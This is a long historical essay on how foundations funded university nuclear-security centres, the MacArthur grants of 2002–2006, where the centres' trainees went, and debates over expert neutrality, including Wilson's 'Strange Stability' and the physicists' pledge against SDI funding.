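The shortage also tended to perpetuate itself, because professors supervise doctoral students. Judith Reppy of Cornell's Peace Studies Program said, "We haven't got a single PhD candidate studying nuclear weapons." Students had lost some interest after the Cold War, but poor job prospects were also a good reason to choose another subject. Von Hippel knew of no new faculty appointment in the field in the country since the Cold War ended.

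All three worked at universities that were about to receive MacArthur money, so they had some reason to emphasize the problem. But Drell had to fight for faculty posts for his scientists at Stanford in the 1980s, when the field had much more money.

### What the foundation offered

The W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Merck Company Foundation stopped funding work on international security in the autumn of 2001, and the fall in technology stocks had shrunk the assets of many of the remaining funders. MacArthur asked outside experts and other foundations what it should do, and many recommended building up university centers.

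In July 2002 the MacArthur Foundation announced its Science, Technology and Security Initiative. The foundation's president, Jonathan Fanton, said that the scientists whom the Manhattan Project and the Cold War had drawn into policy were "passing from service" and needed successors. Doty and Bundy had said much the same 30 years earlier. Ford's centers had trained many people since then, but universities had given few of the scientists among them permanent jobs.

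By August 2003 the MacArthur Foundation had committed more than $50 million over six years. About $12.4 million of this went to nine American universities in the first round. (Physics Today had given lower figures for MIT and Princeton in March.)

| University | First grant | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $2.10 million | Technical research on missile defense, arms reductions and fissile material |
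| Princeton | $1.95 million | Two new tenured posts, in the physical and biological sciences |
| Illinois | $1.35 million | Adding biological and cyber threats to its arms control program |
| Stanford | $1.35 million | Research on nuclear smuggling and the protection of fissile material |
| Georgia Tech | $1.25 million | A new faculty post and fellowships for scientists |
| Maryland | $1.20 million | New forms of arms control based on disclosure |
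| Carnegie Mellon | $1.16 million | Research on vulnerability to terrorist attacks |
| Cornell | $1.11 million | A new faculty post and research on weapons proliferation |
| Harvard | $0.95 million | Continuing six fellowships at Managing the Atom |

The foundation said the initiative would support 10 new tenured posts, along with 100 temporary positions for postdoctoral researchers and mid-career scientists. Physics Today counted five of the tenured posts, at Georgia Tech, Cornell, Princeton, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon. Including Princeton's second post and all three that Illinois hoped to create brings the total to eight, two short of the foundation's figure.

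MacArthur paid the early costs of the new posts, and the universities agreed to keep paying for them if it did not renew its grants after three years. This was a cheaper way to create permanent posts than endowing them. MIT Political Science's *Frank Stanton Chair in Nuclear Security Policy Studies established* reports that the Stanton Foundation gave MIT $5 million in 2012 to endow one chair in nuclear security. At that price, ten chairs would have used up MacArthur's entire $50 million.

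Some universities were eager to promise permanent posts. William Long, who chaired Georgia Tech's school of international affairs, said the university itself had suggested a tenured post. In January 2003 Georgia Tech committed to continuing the program after the grant ended and to hiring an associate professor jointly with its computing, science or engineering college.

### Who got the jobs

Princeton made the most prominent appointment. According to the Daily Princetonian's *Science, security program gets $2.2m* (2006), the 2003 grant allowed the program to recruit Christopher Chyba, who arrived in July 2005. Chyba had been an associate professor at Stanford and a co-director of its center, so his move left a post vacant there.

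Chyba held a joint post in the astrophysics department and the policy school. According to the Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Balancing act* (2006), he had calculated the saltiness of an ocean on one of Jupiter's moons and drafted the Clinton administration's strategy on infectious diseases. Astrophysicists could judge him by his work on the ocean. A joint post suits someone who can keep up two careers, but it is much less useful to a physicist who studies only warheads or plutonium. *Christopher Chyba*, an online biography written no earlier than 2017, still lists him as a Princeton professor. It is less clear what became of Princeton's second post.

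Cornell created a post shared by the Peace Studies Program and the Department of Science and Technology Studies. Kathleen Vogel, who had a doctorate in chemistry, almost certainly filled it. Her curriculum vitae (Vogel 2019) does not mention MacArthur, but it lists a joint appointment in those two units from January 2004. The post ended five years of short appointments at a nonproliferation center, two universities (one of them Cornell) and the State Department, the kind of career that von Hippel and Singer were describing.

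The post also changed what kind of expert Vogel became, or at least rewarded the change. The last chemistry paper on her list of selected publications came out in 2003. Science studies departments examine how scientists produce knowledge, and Vogel mostly wrote about how intelligence agencies assess biological weapons. This work was useful, since a bad assessment of Iraq's biological weapons had helped to start a war, but it was closer to social science than to the calculations physicists did at Princeton and MIT.

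Vogel won tenure at Cornell and left in June 2014 for the political science department at North Carolina State University. She later moved to Maryland and then to Arizona State, where she became an associate dean (ASU News, *Kathleen Vogel appointed associate dean of ASU’s College of Global Futures*, 2025). Once she had tenure, other universities were willing to hire her, one of them into a political science department.

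Cornell may have kept the post. Rebecca Slayton, who also has a doctorate in chemistry, joined the same department in 2014 and later directed the peace studies institute. Protect Our Power's *Rebecca Slayton* describes her research on cybersecurity and the electrical grid. Her start date and research subject fit the post, but Cornell may have hired her for a different one.

Mike Best held the first post at Georgia Tech by January 2006. Georgia Tech's *Sam Nunn School Receives MacArthur Foundation Grant* calls him an assistant professor, which means he did not yet have tenure. Vogel also started without tenure, so the foundation's "tenured" posts were tenure-track positions.

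Georgia Tech was about to look for a second person, and it probably filled the post with Margaret Kosal, another chemist. Kosal was a fellow at Stanford's center in 2004–05, advised the Pentagon for two years, and came to Georgia Tech as a visiting assistant professor in August 2007. In 2026 she is a full professor there. Georgia Tech's *Margaret E. Kosal* describes her work on weapons of mass destruction and on new technologies such as nanotechnology. If she did fill the MacArthur post, her appointment is the clearest success, because she went from a temporary fellowship to a permanent job that still exists.

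The University of Illinois had the most ambitious plans and the fewest visible results. It hoped to create up to three faculty posts in engineering and in the chemical and life sciences, according to its *MacArthur Foundation funds three-year $1.35 million grant to ACDIS*. Singer predicted that the grant would keep the program, ACDIS, among the country's best "for the next quarter of a century." It is not clear that Illinois hired anyone. ACDIS still offered a $10,000 graduate award in the summer of 2025, but the latest lecture it lists was in May 2022. The university has also retired several courses that counted toward the program's undergraduate certificate, including epidemiology and a computer security laboratory, both in areas where Singer had wanted to hire.

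The MacArthur Foundation renewed four of the grants in January 2006 for five years, for a total of nearly $8 million. The grants to Cornell and Georgia Tech again funded faculty posts. Carnegie Mellon's $2 million went to nine research projects with 26 doctoral researchers, and the announcement did not mention a new professor. Its Department of Engineering and Public Policy already combined the two subjects, so it probably had less need of a special post.

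Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist in Cornell's program, later concluded that many recipients had used the money for positions that already existed, while Cornell had followed the terms and created a new one. He was comparing his own university favorably with other recipients, which he did not name. MacArthur had also agreed to some of this in advance, since it gave Harvard money specifically to continue its fellowships. Still, the appointments fit his account fairly well, since only four people are easy to connect with the new posts, and two of those connections are inferences.

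The initiative also did little to replace the nuclear weapons experts whose retirement had worried Fanton. Of the three people whose research is described here, only Chyba worked much on nuclear arms control. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, MacArthur and the universities understandably also wanted people who knew about biology and computers.

### What Cornell promised and what MIT lost

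Cornell kept its promise to MacArthur better than its earlier promise to Ford. To get Ford's 1978 endowment for its Peace Studies Program, Cornell had agreed to give the program $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income, with increases for inflation in line with the university's own budget. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, also told Bundy that the university would look for more endowment money.

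Reppy later discovered the commitment, and in 1983 Robert Barker, a Cornell vice president, drafted a memo about it. He suggested that the university might be "delinquent" and wrote of the search for more endowment, "We have not done this." Evangelista raised the matter with a vice provost in 2016, also without success. Cornell has provided some office space and administrative help, but less of both over time. Even if the payments had started only in 1988 and never risen, they would have totaled more than $1.1 million by 2025, exceeding the original endowment of $750,000.

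Ford could have objected, but by the 1990s it had moved on to other causes, and its staff may not have remembered the agreement. MacArthur's condition had the same weakness, but it probably worked better at Cornell because the money paid for a tenured professor. Nobody outside the small Peace Studies Program would have noticed a missing $30,000, but a tenured professor is very hard to dismiss, and a department will usually fight to refill a tenured post.

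But professors retire, and MIT did not always replace its scientists with other scientists. MIT's *Defense & Arms Control Studies Program Annual Report* (1996) says the program's faculty included "natural scientists and engineers as well as social scientists." Five of the ten people it lists had technical training: Ruina, Rathjens, Postol, George Lewis and Marvin Miller. Of these, only Postol still had a regular professorship. Ruina, Rathjens and Miller had retired from their regular posts, and Lewis was the program's assistant director.

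The MIT Security Studies Program now describes its senior staff as "social scientists and policy analysts," though it still says it integrates technical and political analysis, in almost the same words as in 1996. The scientists' posts had been spread across electrical engineering, nuclear engineering, political science, and a program in science, technology and society. When a scientist retired, the unit that held the post could presumably hire for its own needs. MacArthur's $2.1 million in 2003 expanded Postol and Lewis's technical group, but the foundation did not require MIT to create a professorship in the field.

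A sentence on a website is weak evidence. MIT still has nuclear weapons experts in its Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, and the program can work with them. But this makes the program dependent on other departments' hiring, and that dependence is how it lost its scientists.

MIT did receive permanent money, but it went to political science. The chair that Stanton endowed in 2012 belongs to that department, and its holder, Vipin Narang, is a political scientist. In September 2024 Stanton gave the program another $45 million for a Center for Nuclear Security Policy, with Narang as its first director. That is nearly as much as MacArthur had committed to its whole initiative. According to MIT News' *Enabled by a significant gift, MIT’s Security Studies Program launches the Center*, the money will pay for three fellowships for junior scholars, new senior researchers, faculty research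 and conferences. Some of these people may be scientists, but the announcement mentions no post reserved for one. More money alone would therefore not have solved the scientists' problem, because a donor also has to specify what kind of expert the university must hire.

### The money in 2026

MacArthur did not keep funding faculty posts. A later program put $68 million into regional cooperation in Asia, according to NonProfit PRO's *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation for Peace*. From 2015 to 2020 the foundation spent $100 million on what it called a "Big Bet" on nuclear problems, instead of supporting many university programs as it had before. An evaluation it published in 2021 found that the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed and that the agreements and institutions meant to control them had weakened considerably.

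MacArthur has since stopped funding the field. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin, 2026) reports that the Stanton Foundation has also closed. MIT received its $45 million before the closure, but Stanton had been paying for nuclear fellowships there for years, and other centers will now have to manage without its funding.

The Pentagon ended its Minerva grants for university research in 2025. The grants had usually totaled $15 million to $20 million a year and reached $46.8 million in 2024. Minerva paid for social science, so its end hurts political scientists more than physicists. The government has restored some other canceled research grants.

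Peach and Poulin were summarizing a December 2025 meeting of security scholars at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Participants said that expertise on nuclear weapons had declined in the early 2000s, when terrorism dominated the news, and that too few scholars could now analyze what was happening. MacArthur was trying to rebuild the field in those same years. Participants were especially worried about postdoctoral positions, where new PhDs learn to connect their research to policy.

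The main new source of money is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which recently awarded $5.4 million to 12 of about 500 projects that applied. The awards average $450,000, less than half of what Cornell received in 2003, even before adjusting for inflation.

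## Where the people trained at the centers went

The foundations that paid for the centers wanted a new generation of experts, so the obvious test of their grants is what the trainees did next. None of the centers seems to have published a full record of its trainees' careers. The MIT Security Studies Program reports 128 PhDs and about 82 master's degrees since 1976, or fewer than three PhDs a year. It says only that its graduates went into think tanks, government, universities and the private sector. Security studies at MIT is a field within political science, so most of these graduates are probably political scientists.

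Harvard's Belfer Center has published several totals that are hard to reconcile. For its 50th anniversary, the Belfer Center (2023) said it had been home to nearly 1,400 fellows, while one of its annual reports counts more than 1,700 former fellows and staff. According to the center's own history, over 1,400 faculty, fellows, students and staff have gone on to "influential positions," but the center's *Our Impact* puts this number at more than 1,000. If the 1,400 in influential positions all came from the 1,700, more than four in five alumni would have become influential, which is hard to believe unless "influential" covers most professional jobs.

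Harvard's center had some 400 fellows in its first 25 years and must have had about 1,000 in the next 25. By then it also worked on energy, the environment, cybersecurity and the Arctic, and many of the later fellows probably never studied weapons.

Stanford's CISAC had 399 former fellows in 2016–17 and was hosting another 21. Princeton does not seem to publish a total, but von Hippel describes one or two postdocs at a time, each staying about two years, which implies at most about 45 between 1975 and 2020. Apparently nobody has counted the natural scientists separately from the social scientists, so no one can say how many hybrid experts the centers trained or what each one cost.

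### The jobs they took

The best list of where scientists went comes from Princeton. Von Hippel and Kurokawa discuss 14 former postdocs and doctoral students, most of them physicists or engineers. Eight took university posts, three joined governments, and three went to research or advocacy groups. Von Hippel chose whom to mention, so people who left the field may be missing.

A university job often required more than good work on arms control. Princeton's policy school hired von Hippel outright in 1984, but it later required new professors to belong to another department as well. Von Hippel doubts that the physics department would have accepted him under that rule. When a committee appointed Alexander Glaser as an assistant professor, its engineers insisted that to win tenure he would have to make original contributions to engineering as well as do good policy work. Glaser eventually did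 both.

Scientists moved from weapons laboratories to the centers, as May and Hecker did at Stanford, more often than in the other direction. Li Bin and Hui Zhang came to Princeton from the theory group of China's weapons program. Li went back to run the group's arms control work, but its new leaders were less interested in the subject, and he resigned. Tsinghua University in Beijing eventually hired him, and he has since trained many of China's younger arms control experts.

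Others left the field. Sally Ride, probably Stanford's most famous science fellow, went on to teach physics in San Diego and later started a company that promoted science to schoolchildren. Perhaps half of the early science fellows also went back to science.

### What the training added

Dan Fenstermacher had one of the jobs that most closely matched a center's training. After Princeton he joined the State Department, where he worked on two subjects that Princeton had worked on for years. He led the American effort to convert foreign research reactors to low-enriched uranium, and he led the team that checked whether Russia was keeping its agreement to stop making plutonium for weapons.

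Edwin Lyman had already lost interest in string theory, the subject of his Cornell thesis, when he came to Princeton. An adviser who knew he preferred policy had sent him to von Hippel. Lyman offered to work for free, and von Hippel started paying him after about two months. He stayed for three years, then worked for two advocacy groups. At the second, he helped stop the Bush administration's reprocessing plan. Lyman would probably have left string theory without Princeton, but he needed a place to learn about plutonium.

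Steve Fetter had so many other advantages that it is hard to tell what the centers contributed to his career. In Columbia University AC4's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, he describes growing up near the Three Mile Island reactor and studying physics at MIT, where several professors worked on policy. His thesis adviser there, Henry Kendall, had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists and was a leading critic of official methods for assessing reactor safety. Holdren supervised his doctorate at Berkeley. Fetter also worked at Livermore and held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford.

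Von Hippel recruited Fetter to work with Soviet scientists on detecting warheads. In 1989 Fetter helped measure the gamma rays from the missile on the *Slava*, and he wrote the computer code that matched peaks in the measurements to particular isotopes, a skill he had learned in his doctoral research on radiation doses. On a later visit to a Moscow institute, he saw weeds growing along the fence and small discs of highly enriched uranium that seemed to have no identifying marks. He thought he could have walked out with a handful. He knew security was much better at Livermore, where armed guards practiced defending the plutonium.

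The fellowships probably gave Fetter time and contacts more than knowledge. He had likely met Ashton Carter at Harvard, and in 1993 he went to work for Carter at the Pentagon, mostly on North Korea and then on a review of American nuclear forces. He later spent about five years in the White House science office.

Carter himself had learned nuclear policy before he joined any center. In *How A Divided Congress Could Unite Around Tech* (Politico Magazine, 2018), he recalls that he was a postdoctoral physicist with no policy experience when senior physicists asked him to spend a year at the Office of Technology Assessment. The government planned to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the desert, and his team had to study every alternative, including giant airships. Congress then dropped the shelter plan. He next worked at the Pentagon, then went to MIT in 1982 and Harvard in 1984, according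 to the curriculum vitae in Harvard Kennedy School's *Ash Carter* (2018).

Harvard let Carter combine research with policy, and he was a full professor by 1988. In Harvard Kennedy School Magazine's *Faculty Career Profile*, Carter (2006) says that he had felt stifled in a junior Pentagon job and had taken "exactly zero social science courses in my entire life." While running the Harvard center, he led the 1991 study of the Soviet arsenal and got to know William Perry. In 1993 Perry and Les Aspin, the new defense secretary, brought him back to the Pentagon.

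Carter (2017), in *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, credits his training in physics, rather than a center, with preparing him to be secretary of defense. He may undervalue what he learned from colleagues at Harvard, where he also gained much of the reputation that made him a candidate for high office. But it is misleading to call him a trainee, because he was an employee of the center there and directed it for his last three years.

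Laura Holgate is a better example of someone whose career began at a center. According to the Belfer Center's *Alumni*, she started there as a project coordinator in 1990, then followed Carter to the Pentagon. She later ran the White House office on nuclear terrorism and was the American ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Her work on securing Soviet weapons led directly to her first government job, although having a boss who was moving to the Pentagon surely helped.

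### People the centers did not train

Perry was already eminent when he came to Stanford, so his later term as defense secretary is not evidence that the center trains officials. The center mainly gave him contacts in China and a place to work between government jobs.

James Timbie's connection to Stanford's center is even weaker. Timbie, a physicist, worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and then spent 33 years at the State Department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). Berkley Center's *James Timbie* credits him with a central role in two treaties on nuclear missiles and in the purchase of Russian weapons uranium. He was also the lead American expert in the nuclear talks with Iran. At CISAC's anniversary party, Barton thought, but was not sure, that Timbie had been one of the first students in the arms control course. If Barton was right, Timbie took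 one class about 12 years before the center opened.

Timbie was one of several Stanford physics graduate students who went into policy. Jeffrey Hughes, who interviewed Fetter for Columbia, also names Holdren, Thomas Neff, Richard Meserve and Ernest Moniz, later secretary of energy. Neff proposed the uranium purchase that Timbie helped negotiate. Stanford had no center when they were students, so something else must have drawn them into policy, perhaps the Vietnam protests, which had affected von Hippel when he taught there.

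Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty with Russia in 2009 and 2010, according to CISAC's *Rose Gottemoeller*, and she now teaches at CISAC, Stanford's center. But she majored in Russian at Georgetown, and in *Dick Garwin*, Gottemoeller (2025) says, "I'm no scientist." She told Christians for Impact's *Rose Gottemoeller* that she got her start in 1978 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Her boss there was writing a book on the first strategic arms talks. In the mid-1990s she joined a National Academies committee also abbreviated CISAC.

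Some of the best-known people the centers helped train were social scientists. Condoleezza Rice, a Soviet specialist who became secretary of state, was one of four women with fellowships at Stanford in the early 1980s. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, finished her doctorate in political science at MIT after years as a Pentagon official. They are fair examples of the centers' political training, but not of their ability to produce experts in both the technical and political sides of arms control.

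### Would they have succeeded anyway?

The Belfer Center's alumni page profiles 17 people under the title "The Belfer Pipeline." It identifies only four as research or predoctoral fellows, and one of them, Fareed Zakaria, became a journalist. Eight others worked on the center's staff. Susan Rice joined as a senior fellow in 2017, after serving as national security adviser. None of the 17 profiles mentions training in science.

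The center's history also cites Carter's appointment as defense secretary in 2015 as a sign of its "significant influence." By then he had been away from Harvard for about six years, first rising to deputy secretary of defense and then moving to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

Alumni pages leave out people who never got the jobs they wanted. Even a complete list would not show how much the centers helped their careers, because centers choose able applicants who already want this kind of work, and many of them would have done well without a fellowship. Von Hippel says his applicants often had a history of activism. One of his doctoral students, Josh Handler, worked for Greenpeace for eight years before coming to Princeton and later became an analyst at the State Department.

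People also entered the field by other routes. Edward Ifft, who has a physics doctorate from Ohio State, served on American delegations from the first strategic arms talks to the test ban treaty, according to the European Leadership Network's *Edward Ifft*. He seems to have learned the work inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run policy fellowships for scientists and engineers since 1973, the year of Ford's first grants to the centers. AAAS counts more than 4,000 alumni, far more than any of the centers, though most worked on other subjects.

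A fair test would compare a center's fellows with the finalists it narrowly turned down. Suppose 30 percent of the fellows later worked on arms control in government, but so did 25 percent of the rejected finalists. The fellowship would have added about 5 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 400 in each group, roughly the number of former fellows Stanford had in 2017, the difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection. Several centers would therefore need to pool their records, and few had enough scientists to study separately.

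Job titles are also a poor measure of whether someone became a hybrid expert. An evaluator should look for original technical analysis the person produced after leaving, and for evidence that someone used it in a decision. A study would have to include people who returned to physics and follow everyone for decades, since Carter became defense secretary 33 years after he arrived at MIT.

The centers can fairly claim to have trained people like Fenstermacher and Lyman, and to have started Holgate's career. Their broader claim to have produced the country's leading security officials is much weaker, because many of those officials were already prominent or had learned the essentials elsewhere.

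### Moving between universities and government

At the 2009 party, Perry defended the movement of people among universities, industry and government, which critics call the revolving door. He said that people at a center "build intellectual capital" and then use it in government. He believed this movement gave the United States better judgment on national security than any other country had. Carter made a similar argument in 2006, writing that career officials know the issues well but sometimes "lack freshness."

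Gloria Duffy's career supports part of this argument. She left an arms control group in Washington for Stanford in 1980, when she saw little chance of progress on treaties, and kept working on treaty compliance. When the politics changed, she was ready to go back, and she helped run, under Perry, the program to dismantle Soviet weapons. Without the center, she might have moved to another field.

Critics mainly charge that the system encourages conformity. Someone who wants a government job has a reason not to antagonize potential employers, and officials tend to hire people they already know. Perry and Aspin brought in Carter, who brought in Fetter and Holgate. They were all well qualified, but people who have worked together for years can easily share the same mistaken assumptions. Carter also consulted for Goldman Sachs and sat on the boards of defense research organizations between his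 government jobs, which gave him other relationships to protect.

Dissent did not always end a career. Carter's 1984 study contradicted President Reagan on missile defense, yet by 1986 he was a consultant to Reagan's State Department, and he later advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This is only modest evidence against the charge, since most scientists agreed with Carter about the physics. The evidence would be stronger if a physicist who thought the United States should give up nuclear weapons had been given similar roles.

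Perry was right that the movement carried useful knowledge into government, especially on Soviet weapons. His larger claim about American judgment is unconvincing. McGeorge Bundy, who paid for the first centers, had gone from Harvard to the White House and helped expand the war in Vietnam. Centers also need some people who are not hoping for a government job. Postol had once worked at the Pentagon, but someone who wanted to go back would have had good reason not to spend years proving that Patriot missiles had missed their targets.

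## Neutral experts or advocates

Carter advised the Pentagon and later ran it, while Postol spent years disputing its claims in public. American physicists have argued since at least the 1960s about which of these roles an expert should take, often using missile defense as the example.

Supporters of neutral, private advice argue that officials listen to people who have no cause of their own to promote. Primack and von Hippel did not favor this approach, but their 1974 book, *Advice and Dissent*, contains some of the best evidence for it. In the chapter "Stopping Sentinel," they credit advisers inside the government with helping to block two early missile defenses, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. The big public protests came later, after the Army said in 1967 that it would look for Sentinel missile sites in ten areas, eight of them near major cities. Advisers who join such protests may lose the access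 they need to stop later bad proposals.

But officials can misuse private advice. Primack and von Hippel describe how officials misrepresented what their advisers had told them about Sentinel and its successor, Safeguard. An adviser who had promised confidentiality could not easily correct them. The problem probably got worse after Nixon abolished his science advisory committee. Bridger finds that later administrations drew more of their advisers from military and industrial work and often expected them to approve decisions already made.

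Von Hippel preferred to state his policy goals openly. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), he joined the nuclear freeze movement as well as analyzing its proposals. Princeton's program still favors disarmament. Readers who know an author's goal can check the numbers more carefully, provided the author publishes the whole calculation. Advocacy can bias estimates, but von Hippel's error in estimating Soviet plutonium hurt his own case. It made the Soviet stock look larger than the American one, which would make a freeze harder to sell.

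A third view is that experts who call themselves neutral tend to serve whoever pays them, often without noticing. The historian Benjamin Wilson has made the most detailed case for this.

### Where "strategic stability" came from

*Strange Stability* (Wilson 2025) studies the scientists and strategists who founded arms control in the late 1950s. Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would attack first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. Countries were supposed to achieve it by putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that each side could retaliate after any attack.

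Wilson argues that strategists borrowed this idea rather than working it out from the nature of the weapons, as the usual history has it. Even the term "deterrence" came from criminology, where it meant punishing one criminal to discourage others. In a published excerpt from the book, Wilson writes that the term entered the nuclear debate in September 1951 through Senator Brien McMahon, who had once run the Justice Department's criminal division. McMahon wanted thousands of atomic weapons because they were cheaper than conventional forces. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, also a lawyer, compared deterring the Soviet Union to deterring burglars.

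According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the term "stability" came from classical dynamics, economics and cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. It had several meanings at first. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had worked on control systems, wanted to stabilize the arms race with comprehensive controls that governments would keep adjusting. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, a summary of a talk Wilson gave at Stanford, contrasts this with the static stability of deterrence that strategic analysts preferred. The economist Thomas Schelling's version of static stability won, which mattered because two enormous arsenals can be stable in his sense if both would survive an attack, whereas in Wiesner's sense an arms race that keeps growing is out of control.

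The origin of the word proves little, because a borrowed idea can still be right. Wilson has a better argument in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, an interview about the book. He points out that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability. They then applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they favored for other reasons. Many also worked for weapons contractors or other military institutions, and Wilson says they "always argued for" more research and development to make better weapons.

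Wilson also accuses the experts of pushing disarmament aside. They said that nobody could verify it, and that the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. This argument is serious because ten hidden warheads hardly matter when two countries have 1,000 each, but would give one country a monopoly if both had promised to have none. Wilson replies that the argument was very convenient for the organizations these experts represented. He is right, but the argument could still be correct. A better test is whether the experts who made it then tried to find out how inspectors might detect ten hidden warheads, since that was the obvious next question.

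### The dispute over Bethe and Garwin

Wilson's most contested claims concern Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whose 1968 Scientific American article against missile defense became a model for later scientist-activists. In an admiring essay on Wilson's book *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) writes that Wilson shows the pair first submitted a draft supporting missile defense, and that the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Wilson repeated the charge that the two physicists had served the system they criticized in a January 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which then published four replies. Three came from people with ties to arms control or to Garwin: von Hippel, who had worked with both men; Herbert Lin of Stanford's center; and Garwin's son Tom.

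In the fourth, *Responsibility in scholarship*, Barton Bernstein (2026), a historian of nuclear weapons, went through the documents and found that Wilson had overstated some of the evidence. In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments" about Nike-Zeus, and Wilson dropped the "may." Wilson also wrote that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defense that year, but Bernstein thinks the letter is ambiguous and that Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. Wilson's most serious omission was a warning in a government panel's 1965 report that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage," though he accurately quoted the report's recommendations for more work on missile defense. Bernstein suggests that the 11 panel members may have compromised by offering some research to supporters of the system, who wanted deployment.

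Bernstein's best evidence that Garwin did not hide his work on missile defense is a letter Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, opposing Safeguard. On the first page Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." The letter did not disclose who had paid him, but Bernstein doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. Bernstein does not deny that Bethe had financial ties to contractors, but he asks why Wilson assumes that they shaped Bethe's opinions.

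Some of Bernstein's evidence also supports Wilson. Scientific American announced that the 1968 article would "nullify" the case for any system yet proposed, while Bethe and Garwin wrote only about reducing a system's effectiveness. This left room for a light defense, perhaps of missile silos. Bernstein concludes that a careful reader could have found their position. They therefore opposed missile defense less completely than their admirers believed, which is part of Wilson's argument.

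Wilson therefore seems to be right that the two men were closer to the program than their reputation suggests, but he has not shown that they deceived anyone. It may be hard to learn more, because the government has closed Bethe's papers, the source of six documents in Wilson's article. Some of the book's admirers have not been careful enough. Matias writes that both men were "cashing in" on contracts with weapons makers, months after Bernstein had challenged that claim about Garwin. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) says that scientists like them had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race, but an incentive is only a reason to check someone's work, and anyone can do that without knowing who paid Bethe, for example by checking whether a balloon and a warhead travel together above the atmosphere.

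### From elite advisers to university centers

The evidence in Wilson's dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), is mostly about a small elite that predated the university centers. But Wilson also describes how the same community of experts used foundation money to create the centers. Doty, Drell, Panofsky and Ruina had all advised the government in secret. They brought their ideas to the centers, and Stanford's students learned deterrence theory from the first year of the arms control course.

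The financial part of Wilson's argument applies less well to the university centers. Foundations paid for most of the work at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, and a young physicist on a Carnegie fellowship had no contracts to protect. MIT did take money from the defense industry, but its physicists were among the industry's harshest critics. Princeton is the hardest case for Wilson, because its researchers wanted to stop the production of plutonium and spent years on how inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling warheads, a problem the earlier arms controllers had cited as a reason to dismiss disarmament.

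So Wilson's charge fits the founders better than the people they trained. He does not claim to know how far it applies today. He told the Harvard Gazette that many of the arrangements he found had been hidden from the public, and that it could take a future historian to understand the current ones. He has only a "hunch" that some of the most influential experts of this kind now come from Silicon Valley.

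### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In the 1980s thousands of scientists gave up any claim to neutrality about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) by promising not to take its money. The program's office for funding university research began recruiting in the spring of 1985. It soon had about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic reaction as "immediate and overwhelming." Physicists responded with petitions. According to Physics Today, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright wrote one at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at Illinois.

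The petitions became a national pledge and spread quickly. By October it had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Harvard only a third had signed. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 75 percent of Princeton's physics faculty and 60 percent of its mathematicians supported the pledge. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates and nearly 60 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments.

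The signers argued that the defense would not work and that trying to build it would make war more likely. Both claims can be true. A defense that can stop 100 warheads is useless against an attack with 5,000, but if its owner strikes first and leaves the other side with only 150, it can stop most of the retaliation. Each side then has more reason to strike first, which is why the physicist Sheldon Glashow called SDI "destabilizing" as well as dumb. The signers, who were refusing research money to try to stop a weapons program, used the idea of stability to argue against it, so the idea did not always work the way Wilson describes.

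Physicists could calculate how powerful a laser had to be, but they had no such authority for the claim, in a letter Kogut quotes, that space weapons on both sides would "inexorably lead to nuclear war."

The pledge, which the American Physical Society reprints, also warned that researchers who took part would "lend their institution's name" to the program and help it win support in Congress, even if their research was good and had little to do with weapons. The signers had reason to worry, because the office had just used the academics' inquiries as evidence of enthusiasm.

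One of the best objections came from Jack Ruina, who founded MIT's program and was himself deeply concerned about SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists should judge one another's research on its academic merit, and that if they also judge which causes are just, they damage the intellectual climate, even without a formal rule. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research on campus. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice president for research, believed they had dropped the idea because it would set a dangerous precedent. He saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. A tenured professor could ignore the pledge, but doing so must have been harder for an assistant professor in a department where three-quarters of the people voting on tenure opposed SDI.

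A pledge is also a poor measure of opinion, because people may sign under pressure or refuse for unrelated reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today (1986) reported that these physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one, a margin far too large to be explained by the poll's sampling error of about 4 percentage points. SDI's supporters formed a committee under the physicist Frederick Seitz and told the Senate that thousands of scientists agreed with them, but only about 90 had joined, according to Physics Today.

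The pledge probably had little effect on SDI. In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, people on both sides said it would probably not cripple the program, although opponents hoped it would slow funding in Congress. The office had received 3,000 inquiries, so it had many other people it could fund.

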